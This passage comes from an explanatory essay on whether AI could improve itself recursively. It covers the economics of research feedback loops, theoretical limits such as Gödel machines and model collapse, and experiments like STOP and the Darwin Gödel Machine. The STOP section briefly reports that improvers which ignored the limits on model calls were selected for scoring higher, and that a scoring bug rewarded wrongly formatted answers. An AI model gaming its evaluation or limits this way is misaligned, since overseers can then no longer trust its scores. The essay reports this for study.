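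A more hopeful explanation of the same data is that companies looked for methods that work well at large scale because they expected to have more compute every year. With a fixed stock of chips, they might have looked for and found different methods. Telling the two explanations apart would require measuring algorithmic progress at several sizes of training run, but AI companies have published little about their training compute since 2024.

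### When part of the work can't speed up

Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks applies here. If AI instantly does 90 days of the work in a 100-day research project, but the researchers still wait 10 days for a training run, the project goes at most ten times faster.

The approach to this ceiling is gradual:

| AI's speed on its 90% of the work | Speed of the whole project | Gain from doubling the AI's speed again |
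|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1× | 82% |
| 10× | 5.3× | 31% |
| 100× | 9.2× | 4% |
| 1,000× | 9.9× | 0.4% |

The last column matters most for the feedback loop. At first, doubling the AI's speed nearly doubles the speed of research, but by the third row this effect has almost disappeared. Growth could run away for a while and then stop running away simply because the easy part of the work was finished.

The 10% of the work that AI can't do could shrink. If AI learned to do nine-tenths of it, the maximum speedup would rise from tenfold to a hundredfold. Sceptics of runaway growth therefore have to say which work AI will remain unable to do, and believers have to explain how AI will learn to do it.

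Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar effect within the software, which they call a growth spurt. Suppose building a model requires two processes, each using 50 units of compute, and AI is only good at improving the second. If AI cuts the second process to 1 unit, the total falls from 100 to 51 and efficiency almost doubles. After that, even eliminating the second process would save only one more unit. Some parts of the software also have limited room for improvement. If the routines that carry out a network's arithmetic on a chip already run at 50% of their maximum efficiency, they can become at most twice as efficient.

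AI is likely to do best on the parts of AI research that are cheap to test. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026), by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty, contrasts pretraining with "elicitation", which means getting more out of a finished model through better instructions or a better scaffold. New scaffolds are cheap to test, but finding out whether a change to pretraining will work at full size takes much longer and costs far more. Cunningham and Shetty suspect that such changes may need deep human thought, though they call their comparison "very heuristic".

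AI's abilities could show the same contrast. Cunningham and colleagues think AI could improve rapidly at tasks with easily checked answers, such as coding and mathematics, and more slowly at messier work. The loop depends only on the abilities that help with AI research, so it could accelerate with little visible effect on the rest of the economy.

Data might also run short. Beren Millidge, whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, argues that most of what people call algorithmic progress is really better training data. Companies can probably benefit only once from filtering bad text out of their pretraining data. Material for later training, such as automatically scored practice tasks, seems easier for AI systems to produce in quantity.

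### Can more researchers replace compute?

Compute for experiments is the bottleneck that economists have studied most closely. Epoch AI estimates that about 90% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went on experiments, and only about 10% on the final training runs of its models. If AI supplies a million extra researchers but no extra chips, how much research speeds up depends on how well researchers can substitute for experiments.

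Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma). If compute becomes 1% more expensive relative to researchers, a company minimizing its costs will raise its ratio of researchers to compute by σ%. When σ is above 1, researchers can largely make up for missing experiments by thinking harder about the ones they have. When σ is below 1, researchers and compute are of little use without each other, like drivers and lorries.

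The standard formula for combining two inputs shows how much this matters. Suppose researchers and compute start at 1 each and count equally. Compute stays at 1 while the number of researchers grows:

| Researchers | Research effort, σ = 2 | Research effort, σ = 1 | Research effort, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 30 | 10 | 1.98 |
| 10,000 | 2,550 | 100 | 2.00 |
| 1,000,000 | 250,500 | 1,000 | 2.00 |

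With σ at 2, research effort eventually grows almost in proportion to the number of researchers, so the condition that r must be above 1 still applies. With σ at 0.5, multiplying the number of researchers by a million only doubles research effort. Effort is then practically fixed, and since ideas get harder to find, progress slows no matter how large r would otherwise have been.

When σ is exactly 1, runaway growth is still possible, but it requires a much higher r. Each input's influence then equals its share of spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about a third of the cost of developing AI models went on researchers' salaries. If AI took over that third and compute stayed fixed, doubling the AI labour would raise effort by only 26%, and runaway growth would require an r above 3, which is higher than any of the estimates above.

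*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, tries to estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, for AI research. It argues that an intelligence explosion requires σ to be above 1 and self-improvement to outpace the rising difficulty of new ideas. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from variation in relative prices, and got opposite answers from two versions of their model. In the baseline version σ was above 1, so a shortage of compute wouldn't prevent an explosion, but in the "frontier experiments" version it was below 1, so a shortage would.

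The two versions differ over what counts as enough compute. In the baseline, a given amount of compute is equally useful every year. In the other, useful experiments must grow with the newest models, so the same chips can run fewer of them over time. Nobody knows which version is closer to the truth. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

An AI company could fairly easily collect better evidence. It could randomly vary how much labour and compute its research teams get and see what they achieve. This would be expensive, but Cunningham and colleagues suggest saving money by using AI labour instead of human labour. It would be cheaper still to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice as much of both.

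### Is the loop strong enough now?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* combines these pieces to estimate how strong the loop is now. It tests for "self-sustaining acceleration", which means that AI progress would accelerate with no growth in human labour or compute. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI computes for each model from many benchmarks.

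The calculation follows one improvement around the loop:

1. A company adopts a model that scores one ECI point higher, and its research effort rises by some percentage.
2. Since r is about 1, algorithms eventually become more efficient by the same percentage.
3. Each 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the next model's score, so it takes a gain of roughly 15% to add a full point.

If one extra point of capability raises research effort by at least 15%, the added effort produces at least one further point, and the improvement sustains itself. If the increase is below 15%, each round of improvement is smaller than the last. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research at least 15% more productive.

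The figure in step 3 comes from the past relationship between training compute and ECI scores. Applying it to algorithmic improvements assumes that doubling efficiency raises scores as much as doubling compute, which Gundlach and co-authors' results call into question.

Nobody has measured the effect in step 1 directly, so the paper estimates it roughly. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers faster, and one influential study found that it slowed them down. By spring 2026, Anthropic staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity from using Claude. Spread evenly over 16 points, that is about 9% per point. Reaching 15% per point would have taken a ninefold gain.

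Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration, "though they appear to be strengthening". They consider the fourfold figure very likely to be too high. In a separate survey by METR, technical workers reported gains of between 1.4-fold and twofold. Putting those gains through the same calculation makes the loop look much weaker:

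| Gain in productivity over 16 ECI points | Extra research per point | Strength of the loop (1 is enough) |
|---|---|---|
| 4× | 9% | 0.56 |
| 2× | 4% | 0.28 |
| 1.4× | 2% | 0.14 |

Even these figures may overstate the feedback loop's strength, because they treat a gain in people's productivity as a gain in the whole research effort, and people account for only part of that effort.

However, an average over 16 points could hide a recent rise. If AI gave no real help over the first eight points and the whole fourfold gain came in the last eight, each of those last eight added 19%, which is above the threshold. This split is hypothetical, but it fits the evidence that AI was of little use to engineers in early 2025. The result depends just as much on r. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, as Ho estimated, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%, so the 9% average would exceed it.

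We shouldn't put much weight on 9% being less than 15%. In a note for METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They say the paper gives many reasons why an acceleration might fizzle out, but none of the evidence is overwhelming, and they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

### Naam on diminishing returns and swarms

Ramez Naam, who used Intel as a counterexample to runaway growth, is more confident that the loop is weak. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates that it would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. His estimate doesn't independently confirm Cunningham and colleagues' model, because he cites that model for his chart of the loop's strength. With the lowest figure in METR's survey, the model implies that the loop would need to be about seven times stronger, which is within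 his range.

Naam argues that each increase in AI capability should speed up research less than the one before, and that keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources, so companies may need better AI simply to avoid slowing down. The figures behind r support his claim about resources. Efficiency has tripled each year while staff and chips also roughly tripled, so if the growth of staff and chips slowed, AI would have to fill the gap before it could accelerate anything. But Cunningham and colleagues give a counterexample to his first claim. Going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2, presumably because the early models were no use to researchers. The speed-up from each improvement can grow for a while as AI becomes good enough to help with more of the work, and shrink later.

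Naam expects AI to keep improving faster than almost any other technology has. He says he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

According to Smith, Naam argued in a follow-up post that swarms, large numbers of agents working on a problem at once, are less effective than many people believe. How useful a swarm is depends on λ. If λ is 0.6, a million agents make progress about 4,000 times as fast as one agent. If λ is 0.3, they are only 63 times as fast. Copies of one model may be especially prone to duplicating each other's work, because they have the same training and tend to have the same ideas.

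AI researchers get some of their advantage from speed, which λ doesn't limit in the same way. A team of ten has to divide up a problem, while one researcher who thinks ten times as fast can do each step knowing the result of the last one. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, whom Smith quotes on the other side of the debate, says today's AI systems already work at about ten times human speed. An agent working at that rate day and night would do about 42 times as much in a week as a person with a 40-hour job.

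Patel also compares AI research with mathematics, where AI systems have advanced by being extremely persistent and by connecting ideas from distant fields. He thinks AI research will advance the same way because its results can be checked. The comparison works well for software that an agent can test in seconds, but less well for pretraining. Unlike checking a proof, testing a pretraining idea requires training a model, and thinking faster doesn't shorten the training.

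### Ways around the bottlenecks

Better researchers can help offset a shortage of compute by wasting less of it. If one experiment in ten leads to an improvement and better judgement raises this to one in five, the same chips produce twice as many improvements. Some evidence suggests that AI's judgement is getting better. When Anthropic compared Claude's decisions about AI research with those of human researchers, Claude models released in 2025 did better half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026.

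Raising the success rate helps only until every experiment succeeds. To go further, researchers would have to learn more from each experiment or find bigger improvements. *From Grind to Grasp* defines recursive self-improvement as a sequence in which each system helps produce a successor that can make a comparable improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources. These gains must continue along the whole sequence, so a one-time improvement in judgement wouldn't qualify.

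Experiments should also need less compute as efficiency improves. If efficiency triples, training a test model of a given ability takes a third of the compute, so the same chips can run three times as many tests. If the number of AI researchers and the number of experiments both grow in proportion to efficiency, neither limits the other, so σ hardly matters and the condition for runaway growth is again that r is above 1.

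But that reply depends on small experiments being good enough. In the frontier-experiments version of Whitfill and Wu's model, experiments must grow with the largest models, and that growth can cancel the savings. The compute needed for small experiments may also fall slowly. At the 1.5-fold yearly efficiency gain that Gundlach and co-authors found at small scale, five years of progress would cut the compute needed for a test by a factor of about eight, compared with 243 at a threefold yearly gain.

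AI might instead increase the supply of compute by designing better chips, speeding up their production or earning money to buy more. Davidson and colleagues found that such loops could make up for an r below 1 in software.

Cunningham and colleagues add the strength of the software loop to the strength of the loops that run through money, compute and data. Growth runs away if the total is above 1. With a software loop of 0.56, their most generous figure, the other loops would have to contribute more than 0.44. Nobody has measured those loops, which would require estimating five new elasticities. They currently look weak in the economy as a whole. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. Inside AI companies, however, a loop of this kind is already running, because better models bring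 in revenue and investment that pay for more chips.

These loops are also slower than the software loop, because chips need factories and data centres need sites and electricity. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. If a shortage of compute halted runaway growth in software, more chips could restart it, but probably only years later.

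## Is there a limit in principle to what a system can gain from itself?

No known theorem shows that self-improvement must stop near the human level. There are proven limits on what a program can prove about its own successor, and on how much information it can produce without outside input, but neither is a limit on skill. A more practical obstacle is that even with unlimited chips and electricity, a system needs a reliable way to tell whether a change has made it better.

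### The Gödel machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the rewrite is beneficial. It exists only as a design. The machine starts with one program that works on the task, perhaps badly, and another that searches for proofs. The proofs start from axioms, which are statements the machine takes as given. These describe the hardware, the machine's own code, its surroundings and a utility function, a formula for how well things are going. Self-improvement then works like this:

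1. The proof searcher writes a possible replacement for some or all of the code, including perhaps its own.
2. It looks for a proof that switching now gives higher utility than carrying on with the present code.
3. If it finds a proof, the machine switches. If not, the search continues.

"Carrying on" includes the chance of finding a better replacement later, so the proof also shows that waiting isn't worthwhile. Schmidhuber concludes that the machine can't get stuck with a change that looks good now but shuts out a better one. The machine can even replace its utility function, but only if the new one is provably better according to the old one.

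The design is impractical, partly because there may be no proof that a good change is an improvement. The logician Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Schmidhuber accepts that his machine must ignore any improvement it can't prove, whether because no proof exists or because it lacks the time and memory to find one.

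The search can also take far too long. Schmidhuber's searcher tries many small proof-writing programs and gives longer ones a much smaller share of the time. Suppose there are ten possible instructions, and the program that would find the proof is 20 instructions long. That program gets one part in 10²⁰ of the time, so the search could take about 10²⁰ times as long as running it alone. A successful rewrite could speed up later searches, but the machine has to find the first one with the original search.

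Most improvements to AI also don't lend themselves to proof. It may be easy to prove that a routine is worth replacing with one that gives the same results in half the time. But whether a new training method will produce a better language model depends on messy facts about text and the world, which nobody knows how to write down as axioms. Researchers find out by training a model, and today's AI systems that rewrite their own code also rely on tests.

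### Trusting a successor

In 2013, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied another problem, which arises when a system that reasons by proof builds a successor that does the same. Their agent acts only if it can prove that the action serves its goal. It can't check all the successor's actions in advance, because a better successor will think of plans that the agent didn't. It therefore needs a general guarantee that whatever the successor proves is true. If both use the same axioms, the agent has to prove that its own proof system never proves anything false.

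By Löb's theorem, a consistent system cannot prove that all its own proofs are reliable. Under the theorem, if a system can prove "if this system can prove P, then P is true", it can also prove P. A system that could prove all its own proofs reliable could prove "if this system can prove that 1 = 2, then 1 = 2". It could then prove that 1 = 2, so it would be inconsistent.

A system can sometimes prove that a weaker one is reliable. An agent could therefore build a successor with weaker axioms, and that successor could do the same, but each generation would be able to prove less than the last. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle. They call an agent that produces successors like itself a "tiling" agent, and LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* describes the central problem as how the original agent can trust later ones to keep similar goals.

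The obstacle doesn't show that the successor would be worse or that nobody could build it. People hire colleagues who reason much as they do without first proving that those colleagues never make mistakes. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, though he didn't show that such agents could trust their successors. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches results about that kind of trust for agents that choose whatever has the highest expected utility. This is safety research. A company can run the loop without this theory and still get more capable systems, but it would have no proof that the tenth system had the same goals as the first.

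### Can a program put out more than went in?

Another argument against self-improvement is that a program can't create information from nothing. The Kolmogorov complexity of a program, K, is the length of the shortest program that behaves in the same way. If a program p takes no input and prints a program q, then

K(q) ≤ K(p) + c

where c is a small constant. This is because "run p, then run whatever it prints" is itself a program that behaves like q, and it is only slightly longer than p.

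*Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* is a reply to a Twitter user who thought Kolmogorov complexity made recursive self-improvement impossible. He argued that a more intelligent program predicts more of the world, so it must be more complex, and no program can print one more complex than itself.

In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy reports a proof by Matt Mahoney that the complexity of the *n*th program in a self-improving series grows no faster than the logarithm of *n*. This is because the first program and the number *n* are enough to specify the *n*th program. Writing a million in binary takes 20 digits, so a million generations add only about 20 bits. Yampolskiy takes this to mean that very little knowledge gain would be possible in practice.

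The argument wrongly assumes that a more intelligent program must be more complex. One commenter on the reply imagines two programs that predict the path of a ball thrown on the Moon. The first stores a hundred measurements and draws straight lines between them. The second calculates a parabola from the ball's starting position and velocity and the strength of gravity. The second program is simpler and predicts better. A program can also become more complex by absorbing errors or random digits, which make it no smarter. Kolmogorov complexity also does not include running time, so by that measure a program that does the same work a million times faster is no improvement.

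In *Complexity and Intelligence*, Yudkowsky takes the point much further by imagining a short program that simulates a universe in which life evolves and builds civilisations across many galaxies. Measured by the length of the shortest program that produces it, the whole universe is no more complex than the few hundred bits of that program, but its inhabitants could be brilliant mathematicians. He accepts that a closed system can't solve every mathematical problem. For example, no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. But that limit also applies to the galactic civilisation, so it wouldn't keep an AI near the human level.

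### What AlphaZero learned from the rules

DeepMind's AlphaZero, a more general version of AlphaGo Zero, gained great skill from very little outside information. It learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go from the rules and games against itself. Its network suggested promising moves, and a search looked ahead from them. The network then learned from the moves the search ranked highest and the results of the games, so that it suggested better moves in the next games. AlphaZero surpassed the earlier champion programs in all three games, and *The Entropy of Artificial Intelligence and a Case Study of AlphaZero* (Zhang, Chen and Peng, 2018) describes its play as superhuman.

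AlphaZero's rules and learning method are both short, so apart from any random numbers used in training, the finished player contains hardly more algorithmic information than AlphaZero had at the start. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue that it would clearly be wrong to conclude that AlphaZero learned almost nothing. The rules of chess already determine the best moves in every position, but finding them takes an enormous amount of computation. AlphaZero's training did enough of that computation to make the rules useful for choosing moves.

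*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) gives a formula for a simple version of this. If a ball is in one of 1,024 closed boxes in a row, its position is fixed and takes 10 bits to specify. A searcher has none of those bits before opening any boxes, 5.5 on average after opening half of them, and all 10 after opening every box. The boxes contain the same information throughout, but the searcher can use more of it as more boxes are opened.

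Finzi and Qiu's "epiplexity" measures how much structure an observer with limited computing power can learn from data. Among all programs that run within a time limit, one gives the shortest description of the data, counting both the program and whatever it fails to predict. Epiplexity is the length of that program. Random digits score close to zero because there is no pattern to learn. In Conway's Game of Life, a few simple rules update a grid of cells, and moving shapes called gliders appear. An observer who can't compute every cell can learn how gliders behave instead. Finzi and colleagues conclude that computation alone can create something new to learn, though they don't claim that it will be useful for any particular task.

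AlphaZero also had a reliable check, because the rules of chess determine who has won however badly the network misjudged the position. Similarly, a proof checker can verify a mathematical proof, and timing a program shows whether it runs faster. With such checks, a system can generate almost all of its own training material and still detect its mistakes.

### Models trained on their own output

A language model that trains only on its own text has no such check. Suppose the current model produces text with probabilities Q, and its successor, with probabilities R, trains only to imitate that text. The successor's average error is then

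H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

H(Q) is the unpredictability of the text, which the successor can't change. D(Q‖R) measures the mismatch between the two models and is zero only when they are identical, so the best possible successor is an exact copy. Zenil and colleagues conclude that imitation gives no direction in which to improve.

Real copies are worse because they learn from a limited sample. Ilia Shumailov and co-authors drew wide attention to this in 2024 with their work on "model collapse", which *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes as successive models degrading as their own output pollutes their training data. Rare things tend to disappear first. If a word makes up 1% of the text and the next model learns from a sample of 100 words, there is a 37% chance that the word is missing from the sample. A successor that copies the frequencies in the sample will never produce it, and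 neither will any later model. In this simple setting, the chance that two randomly chosen words differ falls by an average of 1% per generation, to 37% of its original value after a hundred generations. With a sample of a million words, it would fall by only a millionth per generation.

Other researchers replied that collapse depends on discarding the original data. Developers can prevent this damage by adding synthetic text to the human text instead of replacing it. Even a shrinking share of outside data can be enough. In one model that Zenil and co-authors analyse, each generation mixes outside data, with weight α, and the previous model, with weight 1 − α, which multiplies the remaining error by 1 − α. If α is 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4 and so on, the error falls to 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of its original size and approaches zero. If α is 1/4, then 1/9, then 1/16 and so on, the share of outside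 data shrinks too quickly, and the error always stays above half its original size.

This result corrects a stronger claim that *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of the field, attributes to Zenil. The claim is that unlimited self-training needs either symbolic model synthesis (building and testing explicit programs, equations or other models) or a stream of outside information that never fades. According to the newer paper, the outside share can fade to nothing as long as its total influence over all generations is unlimited. But keeping human text in the training data only stops a model from drifting away from that text, so the model needs some other standard to become better than its sources.

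### Do the new proofs put a ceiling on self-training?

*When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) gives a formal limit on closed loops. Let X be the ability that a model is trying to acquire, and let P₁, P₂ and so on be the model's weights after each round. The result is

I(Pₜ₊₁; X) ≤ I(Pₜ; X)

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. A round of self-training can preserve what the weights reveal about X or lose some of it, but can't add to it. The proof assumes that the model's training data contain nothing about X beyond what the weights already contain. Data from outside or a check against correct answers breaks that assumption.

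The result is sound, but like the argument from Kolmogorov complexity, it limits information rather than skill. A student who has memorised the axioms of geometry has, in this sense, all the information about its theorems, but she may still be unable to prove any of them, and she could get much better by practising alone.

Zenil and colleagues' argument is narrower than their title, which claims that self-improvement and the singularity "Are Not Near Without Symbolic Model Synthesis". They say the argument is not a universal proof of impossibility, and they define symbolic model synthesis broadly enough for a neural network to do it. They also write that developers have already started to adopt such methods, naming the recent systems Fable and Astra. So even if they are right, their argument doesn't show that the leading systems of 2026 have reached a ceiling.

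### When a model checks its own answers

A model can judge its own work, which is an intermediate case between having a perfect referee and having none. This helps if the model is better at recognising good answers than at producing them. Yuda Song and co-authors studied this "generation–verification gap" in 2024. Suppose a model gets 60 out of 100 questions right, then accepts 90% of its correct answers and 30% of its wrong ones. It keeps 54 correct answers and 12 wrong ones, so 82% of the answers it trains on next are correct. The gap is the increase from 60% to 82%, or 22 percentage points. If the model accepted correct and wrong answers equally often, the figure would stay at 60% and the gap would be zero.

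This can work well for a puzzle whose solution is hard to find but easy to check. It works badly when the model has a fact wrong, because the model may produce the false answer and then approve it. Further rounds can make it more confident in the mistake. Song and co-authors found that a version of the gap was larger in models pretrained with more compute, but that repeated self-improvement stopped producing gains after a few rounds.

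Work from 2026 is broadly consistent with this. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* reports that most autonomous self-improvement loops level off quickly. It suggests that a system might have to pass a threshold of self-knowledge before it can keep improving, by analogy with John von Neumann's theory of machines that build copies of themselves. The analogy can't show that such a threshold exists or where it would be. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* notes the first proofs that a model can improve by rewarding its own answers, although these cover only narrow cases. It also describes Tom Schaul's more hopeful position that a closed system could master any ability if it had enough capacity, broad enough experience, and informative feedback that matched the goal.

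Schaul's condition about feedback is the hardest to meet over many generations. AlphaZero could use the same rules of chess throughout its training, but a system that keeps extending its abilities will eventually need new tests, and it may have to write them itself. In the Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026), the law and computer science professor Jonathan Zittrain asks how we would know what counts as "better". If each new AI also refines that definition, he says, its descendants could become quite different within a few generations. They might keep scoring higher on their own tests without becoming more useful to anyone.

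### What is the "self"?

The limits on closed loops apply only if the loop is closed, so it matters what the "self" in self-improvement includes. Eryk Salvaggio raises this question in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), an article for Tech Policy Press. He compares a sealed loop to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker until the sound breaks down into noise. He suspects that a swarm of copies of one model would lack the variety needed to avoid this. He also points out that much recent progress comes from training on tasks with automatic checks, and that improving at these tasks doesn't mean improving at everything AI research requires.

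His evidence includes a summer 2026 experiment in which agents worked on the research questions of unpublished papers and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents coped with the engineering but failed to abandon approaches that weren't working. The experiment doesn't show whether later models will share this weakness.

The microphone is a good comparison for a model that trains only to imitate itself. It fits AI companies less well, because their models also learn from human writing, automatic tests, customers and experiments that can fail. If the "self" is just the model, today's loop isn't really self-improvement, since so much of the improvement comes from elsewhere. If it is the whole company, including its staff, chips and data, the company is improving itself as companies usually do. The limits on closed loops don't apply to the company, but it has to wait for things it can't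 produce, such as chips and electricity.

Removing people wouldn't necessarily cut a system off from outside information. Zenil and colleagues point out that an autonomous AI scientist could read instruments, run experiments and send its ideas to independent checkers. It could then discover that it was wrong with little human help.

### Physical limits

In *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI* (2015), Yampolskiy argues that many real problems are too hard to compute for anything but trivial inputs, so an AI that reached the human level would probably not go much further. For example, there are about 60 million billion possible round trips through 20 cities, and the number grows explosively as cities are added. But a delivery company only needs a good route, not a proof that no better one exists. Similarly, AlphaZero plays chess far better than people do without having solved the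 game.

Physics also limits how much computing a given amount of energy can do. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit at room temperature releases at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, uses up to 700 watts and performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. At Landauer's limit, the same power could erase about 240 million bits for every operation the chip performs. Even if each operation had to erase 10,000 bits, a rough assumption, the chip would still use about 24,000 times the minimum energy.

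Overheating and the size of atoms may stop ordinary silicon from improving long before it reaches that limit. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, could in principle go below it. We can't infer from either possibility how much intelligence a given amount of computing can produce. But the human brain runs on about 20 watts, so human-level intelligence is physically possible on roughly a thirty-fifth of the power one H100 can draw.

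## What happened when AI systems were set to improve themselves?

AI systems have produced measurable gains by rewriting their own code and retraining other models, but only in short runs and on narrow tests. In the best-known experiments, the language model that made the changes stayed the same. Few researchers have checked whether a system that improved also got better at finding the next improvement, which it would have to do for the gains to compound.

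### STOP, a program that improves programs

The Self-Taught Optimizer, or STOP, was an early attempt with a language model. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, wrote a short program, the "improver", that takes another program and a way to score it. It asks a language model for better versions and returns the one with the highest score. They then set the improver to work on its own code:

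1. The current improver asks the model for new versions of the improver.
2. Each new version tries to improve a program for a test task.
3. The version that gets the best results becomes the next improver.

The language model, GPT-4, did not change. The test task used strings of ten 0s and 1s, each labeled odd or even according to the sum of certain digits. The program was not told which digits counted, and a few labels were wrong. The average score on new puzzles started at about 61% and rose over one to three rounds, though scores in individual runs could also fall.

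Zelikman and colleagues then took an improver from the fourth round and tried it on five other tasks:

| Task | Starting program | After the original improver | After the fourth-round improver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing grids of text | 43.9% | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Assigning facilities to locations | 20.4% | 20.6% | 22.1% |
| Satisfying a set of logical conditions | 0% | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Splitting a network in two | 0% | 58.7% | 74.2% |
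| The original puzzle with no wrong labels | 50.0% | 59.3% | 81.7% |

Most of the new improvers used better search methods. The most common method kept a list of the best attempts so far and tried to improve each one. Researchers published a similar method for language models only after GPT-4's training data ended in 2021.

With weaker models, the same loop lowered average performance. GPT-3.5 started at 65%, slightly ahead of GPT-4, but its average fell, and only 3 of its 25 runs gained 3% or more. Mixtral, a model with freely available weights, declined more gradually. GPT-3.5 often proposed sensible changes but wrote faulty code for them. One change replaced random pieces of text in a program, which did little harm to short programs but broke the longer improver. Some broken improvers returned every program unchanged, so those runs could not improve any further.

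The scoring also had weaknesses. A bug gave programs that returned their answers in the wrong format an "accuracy" of over 1,000%. When Zelikman and colleagues didn't strictly enforce the limits on how often an improver could call the model, versions that ignored the limits did better, so the loop selected them.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would rewrite itself only after proving that the rewrite was beneficial. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. They began with one simple coding agent that had two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. Each round then went like this:

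1. The system picks an agent from an archive of all the working agents so far, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. That agent reads the logs of its own attempts at a benchmark and proposes a new feature for itself.
3. It writes the feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent tries ten coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive and goes on to more tasks.

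The agents could change their own scaffold but not the model inside it, and they used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for all the rewriting. The rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive also stayed fixed.

After 80 rounds, the best score on SWE-bench had risen from 20% to 50%. On a 50-task sample of Polyglot, a benchmark covering several programming languages, it rose from 14% to 38%. When Zhang and colleagues ran the first and best agents on all of Polyglot, the agents scored 14.2% and 30.7%. The gain shrank from 24 points to 16.5, as one would expect after picking the best of many noisy scores. A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and incurred significant charges for model use.

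The agents made practical improvements, such as viewing selected lines instead of a whole file, and making several attempts at a task and having a model choose the best. On SWE-bench, the best agent roughly matched the leading open-source agent designed by people, but not the leading commercial systems. The archive helped because some useful changes lowered the score at first, as in rounds 4 and 56. A version that always built on its latest agent did worse, since one bad change made later improvements harder.

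The new scaffold also raised the scores of models it had not evolved with. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent scored 19.0% on SWE-bench and the evolved one 59.5%. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the scores were 23% and 33%. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the original's 14.2%, but the agent evolved on Polyglot scored only 24.5% on SWE-bench.

Later systems change how the search works. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), favours agents whose descendants do well, since an agent with a mediocre score may still lead to excellent ones. Hyperagents (2026) lets the system edit its own procedure for making modifications, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026). In AIDE², an outer agent rewrites the scaffold of an inner research agent. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) notes that AIDE² keeps only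 changes that hold up on benchmarks not used to develop them, which guards against lucky scores.

### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) searches for better algorithms instead of a better scaffold, starting from a pool of candidate programs. Gemini, Google's family of language models, proposes edits to them, an automatic evaluator runs and scores the results, and the best programs go back into the pool. People supply the problem and the evaluator. AlphaEvolve worked on many separate problems, so it has no single curve of progress.

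AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49. Google used other results directly in its operations. DeepMind reported that a new rule for assigning jobs to computers recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. AlphaEvolve also sped up a routine in Gemini's training by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%.

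So Gemini helped to train its own successors slightly faster. *Beyond Superintelligence*, an article on the technology site Techstrong.ai, cites AlphaEvolve as a sign that the self-improvement loop "is being built". That is fair, but the gain was small. Halving the training time would take 69 successive savings of 1%, and a model that finishes training sooner isn't necessarily better at finding the next saving.

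ASI-Evolve (2026), from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, applies this kind of search to AI itself. It varies a model's design, training data and learning algorithm, tests the variants, and uses the results to choose what to try next. For the attention mechanism, the part of a model that weighs how much each piece of text matters to the others, it found a design that raised a benchmark score by 0.97 points, compared with 0.34 for an earlier human design. The first gain is nearly three times the size of the second, which New Atlas' *Self-improving AI model has people talking* (2026) misreported as "nearly three times faster at improving itself". Xu Weixian, one of the researchers, said that people always supply the purpose and the core ideas.

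### Karpathy's automated experiments

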